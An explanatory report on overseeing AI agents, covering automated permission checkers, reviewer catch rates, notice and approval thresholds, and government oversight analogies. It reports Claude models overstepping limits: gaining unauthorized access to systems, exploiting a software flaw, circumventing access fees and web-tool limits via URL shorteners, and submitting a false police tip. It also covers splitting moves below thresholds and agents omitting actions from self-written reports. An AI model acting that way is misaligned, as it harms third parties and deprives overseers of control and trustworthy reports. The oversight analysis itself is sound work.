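Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check. The rules let the agent read files and edit inside the project without it. For other actions, a quick first stage gives a yes or no and errs toward blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. They don't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade them to make a bad decision, or files and web pages, which may contain injected instructions.

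This version blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. If ten actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the check would stop about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones, so most of its refusals would be mistakes. These mistakes do little harm as long as the agent can find another way to do the work. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

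In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the history of shared code. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of an earlier version of the checker, found much weaker results when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

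Anthropic describes incidents inside the company that the automated check stopped, and it also has some evidence from ordinary use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. However, users chose the mode themselves, and people who prefer manual approval may work on different things.

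By November 12, 2026, the automated check was the built-in default for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Another model now ordinarily approves such an agent's actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is sensible if they don't also have to approve everything else.

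### What waiting costs

The reviewer's time is the easiest part of *c* to measure. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on their 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Delay is harder to measure, and it can raise costs without anyone recording approval as the cause.

The best evidence is a field experiment that Bandiera, Best and colleagues ran with the provincial government of Punjab, Pakistan, and reported in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021). It studied officers who buy supplies for public offices. The Accountant General's office had to approve the paperwork before an officer could pay a vendor. It could demand more documents, and its power over the officers came mainly from its ability to delay approval.

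The researchers randomly assigned 688 offices to four groups, and 587 took part. One group carried on as before. A second group gained autonomy. Each officer in it received 100,000 rupees in cash (about $1,000) to spend without prior approval and, for other purchases, an official checklist of the documents the approver could lawfully require. A third group could earn bonuses of up to two months' salary for getting good value, and the fourth got both autonomy and bonuses. The cash was still subject to audit after the end of the year, so the officers who received it had moved from prior approval to something like spending freely while keeping records.

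Bandiera and colleagues compared prices across more than 21,000 purchases of 25 standard goods, such as printing paper, adjusting for the exact variety of each good. Autonomy lowered prices by 8 to 9 percent, without a detectable change in what the offices bought or how much. Bonuses alone lowered prices by about 3 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

The gain from autonomy depended on the approver. The researchers could not directly measure how obstructive each district's approvers were, so they used the share of purchases approved in June, the last month of the fiscal year. A high share suggests that approvers delayed paperwork until the budget was about to lapse. Autonomy saved nothing where less than 22 percent of approvals came in June, but it lowered prices by up to 20 percent where approvers were slowest. Bonuses worked only under quick approvers, because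 an officer who wants a better price can do little to get one if someone else holds up the payment.

Bandiera and colleagues did not plan the June comparison before the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the average price effect. The measure also can't separate slowness from corruption. An approver may be lazy or may be waiting for a bribe, and suppliers who expect late payment will charge more in either case.

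The 8 to 9 percent is a net figure. Officers with autonomy may have wasted or stolen some money that an approver would have saved, but the approvers had been costing more than that. In the researchers' model, approval lowers prices only if approvers are sufficiently better than the officers they oversee. In their example, a good officer acting alone pays 100 and a bad one pays 123, so the average price without approval is 111.5 if half the officers are bad. The example's other prices imply that, with the same officers, approval raises the average to 121.5 if half the approvers are also bad, but lowers it to 109.5 if only one approver in ten is. "Bad" approvers include those who are merely slow.

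That last point is the easiest to apply to AI agents. The manager of the speech project isn't seeking a bribe, but a day's delay in lending 40 processors still means 960 fewer processor-hours for the translation team, which may respond by asking for more than it needs. The Pentagon has similar complaints about slow approvals in Congress. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a column on the experiment, recommends greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterward. The evidence supports this for small purchases of standard goods, where colleagues had already decided what to buy and an auditor could later check the price. It is much less relevant to letting an agent share customers' calls, because an audit can't undo the sharing.

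### What a reviewer must be shown

A reviewer cannot enforce limits that nobody has stated. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated approvers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The tasks included clearing out old files and canceling jobs on a cluster, and the requests often left out whose files or jobs the agent could touch. The approvers let through 54, 93 and 80 percent, respectively, of the actions that went beyond the intended scope. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

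Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, for example that the agent could delete only test files belonging to a certain user and component. Misses on the same actions fell to between 8 and 26 percent. The approvers also blocked fewer legitimate actions, 2 to 3 percent instead of 10 to 42. Stronger models had brought no such improvement. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. In the delegation model, the extra sentence reduced *b* and raised *q*. However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and a real manager would forget some of the conditions.

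Even with clear terms, a request can look harmless because the harm lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and nothing in the request shows what the file contains.

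They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and varied what the volunteers saw:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original terms and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
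| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Showing reviewers the full log instead of the short description raised the catch rate from 45 to 67.5 percent. Arranging the same facts better seems to have helped further, but the statistical uncertainty is wide enough that it may have had no effect. The better information took twice as long to read, and reviewers who had it refused slightly more harmless requests.

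The arrangement that did best quoted the user's restriction word for word and took the tool, file and recipient from the system's own record, since the agent's description might be wrong. It also described the combined effect of the proposed action and the earlier steps in one statement, linked to the evidence, and marked any gaps. Most permission prompts offer far less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that prompts show commands and not their effects. A user who approves a command to run a short setup script, for example, approves whatever the script contains.

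*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that a system should establish whose authority the agent is using and through which chain of delegation it came. This matters for the loan of processors because the agent can start jobs under any project's name, even when it has no right to do so. Besides the particulars of the loan, a good request would list any loans already made that week and quote the condition another department set when it paid for the processors, which is that only the speech project may use them. A manager who read that condition would probably refuse the loan within seconds.

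### Where scarce review should go

Nobody can review every request that carefully. Anthropic says that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Reviewing 200 requests at 33 seconds each would take an hour and 50 minutes, and the catch rate would probably fall long before the end.

The simplest remedy is to make most requests unnecessary. A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can act freely because it can't affect anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. With the same reduction, the 200 requests would fall to 32, which would take about 18 minutes to read. Like a hard cap, a sandbox works only if somebody has set its limits correctly. Some systems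 also let a principal review a whole plan before the agent carries it out, although any departure from the plan should need a new request.

For the remaining actions, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* suggests sorting by how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. The delegation model adds a third factor, how much the principal and agent are likely to disagree. Review is worth *qb*² − *c* more than letting the agent act freely, so doubling the disagreement *b* makes a given catch rate *q* worth four times as much. The manager and the speech agent probably agree on which recordings are useful, so reviewing each purchase would achieve little. They are more likely to disagree about lending processors, because the agent has no information about contracts and deadlines.

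*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calculates how much review a quality target requires. If an agent makes a share *s* of its decisions correctly without help and the target is *p*, a reviewer who catches a share *q* of errors must review at least a share (*p* − *s*)/((1 − *s*)*q*) of decisions. For an agent that is right 90 percent of the time and a target of 95 percent, a reviewer who catches 89 percent of errors must review 56 percent of decisions. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6 percent, the target is out of reach, because reviewing every decision would raise accuracy only to about 91 percent. The formula treats all decisions alike, so a reviewer who can pick out the doubtful ones needs to review fewer.

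A principal who relies on such figures needs to know how often its own reviewers catch bad requests. It can measure this by occasionally planting some, as in Anthropic's study. Planting them might also keep reviewers more alert, if Yan's participants were careful because bad requests were frequent.

Review can also make an agent look better than it is. In one of Azevedo's examples, an agent is right two thirds of the time and its reviewer corrects 70 percent of the errors. The finished work is then right 90 percent of the time, which is 35 percent more often than the agent alone. A principal who sees only the finished work may decide that the agent no longer needs review, and would then lose the corrections that made the work so accurate. The manager should therefore judge the speech agent by all the loans it asked to make, including those the reviewer refused.

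## What notification gives the principal

Notice costs a principal less than prior approval, because the agent doesn't have to wait and the principal can skim most of the messages. A manager with no time to approve 200 requests a day might still look down a list of 200 moves. The list protects the manager from a bad move only if four things are true:

1. The manager learns of the move.
2. The manager learns of it in time to limit the harm.
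3. The manager can tell a bad move from a good one.
4. The manager can make the agent stop, or make somebody pay afterward.

Because all four conditions are necessary, a notice rule can look sound at every step and still be weak. If each condition holds 80 percent of the time when the earlier ones hold, notice protects the manager from only 41 percent of bad moves.

A late notice still has some value because it can help the manager write better terms for the next project. An agent that expects to have to explain a move may also decide against it, though probably only if it has something to lose from a poor explanation.

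### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that political scientists who accused Congress of neglecting its duty to oversee the agencies were looking for the wrong kind of oversight. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative. With a "fire alarm", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to inspect an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and it acts when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms. With patrols, Congress spends much of its time examining agencies that have done nothing wrong and misses violations outside its sample. A complaint usually points to a violation that has hurt somebody, who has also done the work of finding it.

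An agent that reports its own move may present a bad move as a good one. Unlike someone who raises a fire alarm, it is not threatened by what it reports. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a dispute among scholars about this problem. Some assume that expert bureaucrats will mislead legislators, and conclude that delegating power amounts to giving it up. Others assume that oversight is enough to prevent this. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends largely on whether anyone can check the agent's account, and on what happens to the agent if that account is false. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, mostly sides with the second group, arguing that oversight significantly affects agencies even though Congress is poorly designed for it.

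A notice can work like a fire alarm if it also goes to the people whom the move would hurt. The manager of the speech project may have forgotten the condition that another department set when it paid for the processors. Sending that department a copy makes it much more likely that somebody recognizes the loan as a bad one, because the department will remember the condition. But the department may also object to good loans, and people who share responsibility for reading notices may each leave the job to the others. More copies also mean more reading, and Riccard and Fiorentino list the burden of notifications on Congress among the problems with Congress's own system.

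### Arms sales

Advance notice suits arms sales because they are large and few enough for committees to study one by one. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024) sets out the rules as of that August. The President must notify Congress 30 days before the government concludes a sale of major defense equipment worth $14 million or more, other defense articles and services worth $50 million or more, or construction services worth $200 million or more. For NATO members and five other allies, the period is 15 days and the thresholds are higher. The sale may go ahead unless Congress passes a law against it, and the notice period keeps running while Congress is in recess.

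The notice also has to stay accurate. If the equipment becomes more capable or more sensitive before delivery, the President must report the upgrade at least 45 days ahead, and a large enough upgrade requires a new notice.

This arrangement has almost never worked as a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) counts 274 resolutions of disapproval since 1974. Only one became law, and it led President Reagan to postpone an arms sale to Jordan. As of August 2024, no such resolution had blocked a sale outright.

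One reason is that blocking a sale now takes more votes. Under the original rules, simple majorities in both chambers could stop a sale, and the President had no say. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress could not veto executive decisions without sending the measure to the President. Congress changed the arms law in 1986, so stopping a sale that the President wants now takes two thirds of each chamber. That spring both chambers voted by large margins against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him.

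Even so, Reagan dropped the portable Stinger missiles from the sale on the day of his veto. In 1981 he had won a close Senate vote on surveillance aircraft for Saudi Arabia only after making written commitments. Congress later required the President to certify that those commitments had been met before the aircraft were delivered. When members objected in 2016 to subsidizing F-16 fighters for Pakistan, the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer lapsed.

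Much of this bargaining happens before the formal notice. In 1976 the Pentagon promised Congress informal warnings, and since 2012 the State Department has given the two foreign affairs committees 20 to 40 days for a confidential review. A member with serious concerns can place a hold, and the department then generally doesn't send the formal notice. The Congressional Research Service cites the department's inspector general as saying that the department could legally proceed anyway. Presumably the department holds back because it will need the same committees for the next sale, a motive that an AI agent with a two-week task doesn't have.

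So the count of blocked sales understates what notice has given Congress. It is hard to say by how much. Some of the altered sales might have changed without any objection, and nobody can list the sales that an administration never proposed because it expected opposition.

The President can also skip the wait by declaring an emergency and justifying it in detail. In May 2019 the Trump administration did this for 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, the House passed three of them, and the President vetoed those three. The Biden administration used the same power three times for Ukraine and twice for Israel. With the waiver, Congress gets only Inagaki's level 6.5, an announcement with no time for a veto. Congress can still pass a law to block a sale until delivery, but if it does so after the contract is signed, the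 government may owe damages and will be embarrassed in front of the buyer.

A company's manager can veto an action more easily than Congress can, with one message instead of a two-thirds vote. The record on arms sales is therefore weak evidence against notice where the software enforces the manager's veto, but it does count against a notice rule that makes objecting difficult.

### Late notice in Iran-Contra

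Congress also receives notice of covert action, secret operations to influence events abroad. The law requires the President to keep the intelligence committees informed but expressly allows operations without their approval. Under the 1980 version, a President who gave no advance notice had to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

On January 17, 1986, Reagan authorized arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress until he said otherwise. Congress found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed the dealings. By then officials had also diverted part of the profits to the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had restricted the government from aiding. The diversion was a separate reallocation, and Reagan maintained that nobody had told him about it either. Prompt notice of the sales would not necessarily have revealed the diversion.

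In December 1986 the Justice Department argued that "timely" left the President almost complete discretion over when to report covert actions to Congress. The Senate passed a 48-hour limit in 1988, but it never became law. Since 1991 the President has had to approve each covert action in writing and, normally, report it before it begins. When the President gives no prior notice, the law still requires a report "in a timely fashion".

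Holding people accountable afterward only partly worked. Appeals courts threw out the convictions of Oliver North and John Poindexter, two central figures in the Iran-Contra affair, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people in 1992. If the speech agent's terms told it to report loans "promptly", the agent would decide what that meant, whereas software can check a ten-minute limit.

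### When the agent controls the channel

OMB, the President's budget office, releases agencies' money through apportionments, which were long hard for outsiders to see. In 2022 Congress ordered OMB to post them on a public website within two business days, and it later made the requirement permanent. A group expecting a grant could then check whether OMB had released the money and raise the alarm if it hadn't. So could GAO, which investigates impoundments.

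In March 2025 OMB took the site down, arguing that apportionments contained sensitive information about decisions still in progress. Two watchdog groups, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington and the Protect Democracy Project, sued. In July federal judge Emmet Sullivan ruled that the removal was illegal. He rejected OMB's claim that the documents concerned unfinished decisions, because an apportionment legally binds the agency that receives it. In August an appeals court refused to suspend the order during the appeal, and OMB restored the site.

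The duty to give notice remained in force, but the public received no notice for nearly five months because the agent controlled the channel. Congress depended on private groups with lawyers to bring the case and on a court willing to act.

If an AI agent lends computing time between projects and writes its own daily summary, it could leave out a loan, and the manager would see the same summary as on a day without loans. It would be safer for the cluster to notify the manager whenever a job starts under another project's name. Sending a regular message even on days without loans would also help, because the manager could then notice if the messages stopped.

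### How much an agent can spend before it stops

With notice after the fact, the possible loss depends on time. Let *r* be the rate at which the agent spends, *d* the delay between the first bad payment and the notice, and *s* the time the principal then takes to read the notice and stop the spending. The agent spends for *d* + *s* in all. If there is also a hard cap *C*, the exposure is

*E* = min(*r*(*d* + *s*), *C*).

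Suppose the speech agent misreads its instructions and starts buying useless recordings at $40 a minute. Its report goes out six hours later, and the manager needs 30 minutes to react. In those 390 minutes, the agent spends $15,600 of its $20,000 budget.

| Reporting delay | Response time | Exposure without a lower cap | Exposure with a $5,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 30 minutes | $20,000 | $5,000 |
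| 6 hours | 30 minutes | $15,600 | $5,000 |
| 6 hours | 5 minutes | $14,600 | $5,000 |
| 5 minutes | 30 minutes | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| None | 30 minutes | $1,200 | $1,200 |

The first row would come to $30,000 if the budget didn't run out first. That row matters for an agent that reports every 12 hours, because a mistake that begins just after a report goes unreported for the full 12 hours. The average is six hours for mistakes that begin at random times.

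A manager who answers in five minutes instead of 30 saves only $1,000 when the report is six hours late. With the $5,000 cap, the agent runs out of money after 125 minutes, so notification reduces the loss only if the report and the response together take less time than that. The formula counts every payment after the first bad one as lost, so it overstates the loss if sellers give refunds and understates it if the agent speeds up or starts copies of itself. Ten agents making the same mistake, each with its own $20,000, would spend $156,000 in six and a half hours.

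Cloud computing budget alerts are a familiar example of this problem. Customers can set a budget and receive an alert when spending passes it, but an ordinary alert doesn't stop further spending, and Google's documentation has long warned that setting a budget does not cap spending. The alerts also rely on billing data that arrives late. Amazon's documentation has said that updates are typically eight to 12 hours apart.

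An alert set at $1,000 therefore doesn't limit the bill to $1,000. If the data is ten hours old and the customer takes 30 minutes to respond, an agent spending $40 a minute will have run up a bill of $26,200. Customers can connect the alert to a program that shuts the service down, but this removes only the 30-minute delay, and the bill still reaches $25,000. An alert alone may still be preferable, because a shutdown in the middle of a busy day can cost a business more than the overspending. This argument is stronger for a shop's website than for an experiment in speech recognition.

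### How long AI agents' actions go unnoticed

Six hours is short compared with some recent delays. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had a record of one case from January 2026 for about seven months before discovering it in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that contained it.

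Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Four incidents are a small test of the search, but a patrol on this scale was impractical when McCubbins and Schwartz wrote. They argued against patrols partly because an overseer can examine only a sample, which is becoming less true for AI agents.

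The continuing review also found less serious behavior, which Anthropic disclosed on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used URL shorteners to get past the limits of their own web tool. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders cannot tell how common such behavior is.

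On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip through a Philadelphia police form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. If the model had been required to report only breaches of these rules, it might not have reported the tip.

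Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, 81 days after it arrived. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam filter had prevented the harm, but it had also kept the police, who were best placed to complain, from knowing about the tip. By contrast, the operator of da.gd, one of the URL shorteners, did contact Anthropic.

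Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This is in effect a hard limit while it works on faster notice.

People who watch an agent work can learn of a bad move within seconds, and experienced users seem to rely on this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when the tool still asked for manual approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

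Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but users who approve every step have less need to interrupt, so some of the rise in interruptions would occur even if experienced users watched no more closely. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from others from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

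The study also didn't measure how often users who were watching caught and interrupted harmful actions, since nobody planted dangerous commands to see whether they would notice. Claude classified the reasons for interruptions. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32 percent, followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17 percent. Many of these interruptions had little to do with stopping a harmful action.

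Watching an agent is easiest when its turns are short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, in which an agent spending $40 a minute would spend $30. The longest 0.1 percent of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, in which the same agent would spend more than $1,800, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Interrupting an agent also can't take back an email it has sent to a customer. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, but even an immediate notice would have come too late for those roughly 8,000 actions.

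## Thresholds, and moves split to stay below them

Managers do not have time to review every move carefully, and a notice may arrive after the money has gone. Many principals therefore set a threshold above which the agent must ask first, while smaller moves can be reported later. This saves a lot of reading but weakens the rule, because an agent can make one large change through several moves that are each too small to need approval. It may do this without intending to avoid review.

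### The defense rule for fiscal 2026

The Department of Defense has had a threshold of this kind for decades. The version for fiscal 2026 appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, the explanatory statement for that year's defense spending law. It works in five steps:

1. The department identifies the budget line that a move would affect. In procurement and research, a line is the most specific item in the budget tables, such as one type of missile.
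2. It looks up the line's baseline, the amount from which Congress counts all later changes.
3. It works out the limit. This is $15 million or, for a procurement or research line, 20 percent of the line if that is less.
4. It adds the new move to all earlier moves into or out of the line.
5. If the total exceeds the limit, the department must ask the congressional defense committees first. Otherwise it may move the money and report it afterward, quarterly for procurement and research and annually for personnel and operations.

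The department thus gives notice after the fact below the limit and needs prior approval above it.

For a $40 million procurement line, the limit is $8 million, because 20 percent of the line is less than $15 million. The department moves out $3 million in December and another $3 million in February, for a total of $6 million. A third $3 million move would bring the total to $9 million, so the department has to ask first, even though the move is no larger than the earlier ones.

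Without a running total, all three moves would go through. If the rule instead allowed any cut of up to 20 percent of the money left in the line, three full 20 percent cuts would reduce the line from $40 million to about $20.5 million.

The receiving line has its own limit. If the first $3 million went to a $12 million line, whose limit is $2.4 million, the department would have to ask for approval before that first move.

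For lines above $75 million, 20 percent is more than $15 million, so the dollar limit applies. That limit can be very strict for large lines. The baseline for the Army's enlisted pay is about $32.5 billion, and $15 million is less than 0.05 percent of that.

These baselines come from the Department of Defense's *Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026), which lists the department's request, Congress's changes and the resulting amount for each line. The department sent it to the committees on March 4, 2026, a month after the spending law passed and five months into the fiscal year, and put the cost of preparing it at about $226,000. McGarry (2020) explains in the CRS report *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities* that the department normally may not reprogram any money until the committees have the baseline. The baseline can change after that, for example when a new law adds money or the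 committees approve a move.

A company can record an AI agent's baseline much more easily by saving a copy of the budget where the agent can't edit it. It should also decide whether to subtract returned resources from the running total. If it does, the speech agent could lend the same 20 processors every night and never approach its limit, even though the speech project would lose those hours of processor time each night.

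### A lower threshold for notice

The Department of Homeland Security had a different rule for fiscal 2023, which Riccard and Fiorentino quote in full. It had to give the appropriations committees 15 days' notice before increasing a program by more than $5 million or 10 percent, whichever was less, or cutting one by 10 percent or more.

| Size of line or program | Defense must ask above | Homeland Security must give notice of an increase above | Homeland Security must give notice of a cut of at least |
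|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $40 million | $8 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| $100 million | $15 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| $500 million | $15 million | $5 million | $50 million |

*The defense column applies to procurement and research lines.*

Homeland Security had a lower threshold, except for cuts to programs above $150 million, but it could go ahead once the 15 days were over. Pairing a lower threshold with notice is sensible, since notice usually takes both sides less effort than approval and a principal can require it more often.

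The Homeland Security clause has no provision for running totals. Read literally, it would have let the department take $19 million from a $200 million program in four moves of $4.75 million, each to a different program of more than $50 million. No program would have grown by more than $5 million or 10 percent, and the $200 million program would have lost 9.5 percent. The committees would probably have objected once they found out, but the size limits alone would not have required the department to tell them beforehand.

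### Triggers that ignore size

Some moves need approval regardless of size. According to McGarry, the Pentagon must get approval before it starts or ends a program, or buys more of a major item, such as an aircraft or a ship. Size is a poor test of whether such moves need approval, because a new program may cost little in its first year and a great deal later.

The Pentagon must also get approval before it cuts a "special interest item", meaning one where Congress changed the amount in its tables or provided money "only for" a stated purpose. For example, Congress added $600,000 for marksmanship training in the Army National Guard. The Pentagon needs approval to take any of that money, although it could take $14 million from many larger lines without asking.

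The two departments' rules differ most on items that Congress has refused to fund. A statute bars the Pentagon from moving money to such an item. Homeland Security could do so in fiscal 2023 after 15 days' notice. The notice let the committees object again, but they could not block the move on their own.

All these triggers have equivalents in the speech project. Some processors are reserved for this project, which works like an "only for" condition, so lending even one of them should need approval. So should shutting down an experiment or lending to a team for the first time. If the manager refuses a loan to the translation team on Monday, a smaller loan to the same team on Tuesday should need approval too. For this to work, the software has to record the refusal, because another copy of the agent may not have that information.

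### How many moves Congress reviews

McGarry counted 2,233 actions that the Defense Department published for fiscal 1999 through 2019. The department classified 581 of them, or 26 percent, as prior approvals. More than half of the 2,233 were internal actions, which move money within the budget without changing its purpose. Most of the rest carried out transfers that Congress had specifically authorized, or concerned military construction and housing.

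The count behind the 26 percent leaves out every move below the threshold, so the figure is not the share of all moves that needed approval. Moves below the threshold may be far more common. The Air Force alone reported 128 in its unclassified research accounts in one quarter of fiscal 2018, while the whole department averaged about 28 prior approvals a year. The count of approvals is also too low in one respect, because the department combines many requests into a large annual package that counts as one action.

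In fiscal 2019 the department submitted 13 requests worth $5.9 billion, an average of about $450 million each. The committees approved 76 percent of the money. The funds they refused included some for cybersecurity personnel and for the new Air Force One. These refusals suggest that the committees read the requests, which is easier with 13 a year than with the dozens or hundreds a day that a programmer may get from an AI agent. But we can't tell what share of the bad requests the committees caught, because nobody knows which requests deserved refusal.

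### The Army's request for higher limits

For fiscal 2026 the Army asked Congress to raise the limit from $15 million to $50 million for procurement and to $25 million for research, a proposal it called Agile Funding. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the department to "improve budget flexibility", according to Federal News Network. The committees rejected the request and discouraged the department from making similar ones.

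The Pentagon has long complained that approval can take months, counting its own review as well as Congress's, and that the percentage limit leaves small programs too little room to adjust. Inflation also tightens any fixed dollar limit. The procurement limit is lower than the $20 million it was in fiscal 2003, even before adjusting for inflation, partly because Congress cut it after the department paid for border barriers without asking. In 2018 a panel that Congress had set up to recommend defense buying reforms proposed raising the limits to $40 million for procurement and $20 million for research, to restore their earlier value relative to prices and the defense budget.

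In its statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee blames much of the delay on the department, saying the committees spend a significant amount of their time waiting for details that should have come with the requests. It also argues that moving money mid-year without enough oversight creates uncertainty for the affected programs and their suppliers, which can delay development and production. The committee complains that the department has offered no quantitative analysis to support higher limits, but it gives no figures for the delays either.

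The point about uncertainty seems sound and also applies to computing. A translation team that plans its work around borrowed processors will suffer if an agent can withdraw them without asking. The point about missing details is a reason to write better requests, whatever the threshold.

Higher dollar limits would also have done little for small programs. With the 20 percent limit unchanged, a $40 million line would still have had a limit of $8 million, and only lines above $75 million would have gained. The 2018 panel's proposal to raise the percentage from 20 to 50 would have helped small programs more, but Congress had not adopted it by 2020, and the percentage was still 20 in fiscal 2026.

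The committees did approve all 13 of the Army's requests to merge budget lines. Suppose two lines of $40 million, each with a limit of $8 million, become one line of $80 million. The merged line has a limit of $15 million, and money moved between the two original lines doesn't count toward it. The Army can now move more money without asking, although the committees describe the mergers as adding flexibility without increasing reprogramming authority, which is true of the written limits. Merging lines lets Congress choose where to allow this, whereas a higher threshold would apply to every large line.

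The limits could change again for fiscal 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a committee draft in mid-November.

### Small arms transfers with a large total

Congress must receive notice only of large arms sales. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) found that the department regularly approved transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates below the thresholds for notice. Some were components for precision-guided munitions. Members of Congress had placed holds on such components in larger sales, citing civilian deaths from airstrikes in Yemen.

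CNN (2020) reviewed an unredacted copy and reported 4,221 of these small transfers since January 2017, worth an estimated $11.2 billion in total. This was more than the $8.1 billion of sales for which the administration had bypassed the notice period in 2019 by declaring an emergency.

The total doesn't show that anyone divided larger sales to avoid notice. The transfers averaged about $2.7 million, far below the $14 million notice threshold for major defense equipment, and two countries with large American-equipped forces presumably buy many parts. The law did not require notice of these transfers. According to Townhall, a senior State Department official said that the inspector general had "misidentified" the cases and that every administration since 1976 had followed the same practice. Even if that is right, Congress could hold up a large sale of munitions while components for similar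 weapons went to the same buyer in small lots.

A running total for each buyer would have revealed this, but notifying Congress each time the total grew by another $14 million would have produced about 800 notices in less than four years. A narrower rule would have been better, such as one requiring notice of transfers of any size that included components under a hold.

### Contracts just below the limit

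Data on government contracts show how officials behave near a threshold. Economists sort the contracts into narrow bands by value and count them. Without a threshold, the count should change smoothly from one band to the next. If unusually many contracts fall just below the threshold and unusually few just above it, a pattern economists call bunching, officials are probably adjusting contracts to stay below it.

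Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let public bodies preselect potential contractors for contracts below certain thresholds. They found that contract values bunched just below those thresholds after the reform. The bunching was clear in construction and services and weaker in goods. Szucs studied the same behavior in Hungary, according to a VoxEU column.

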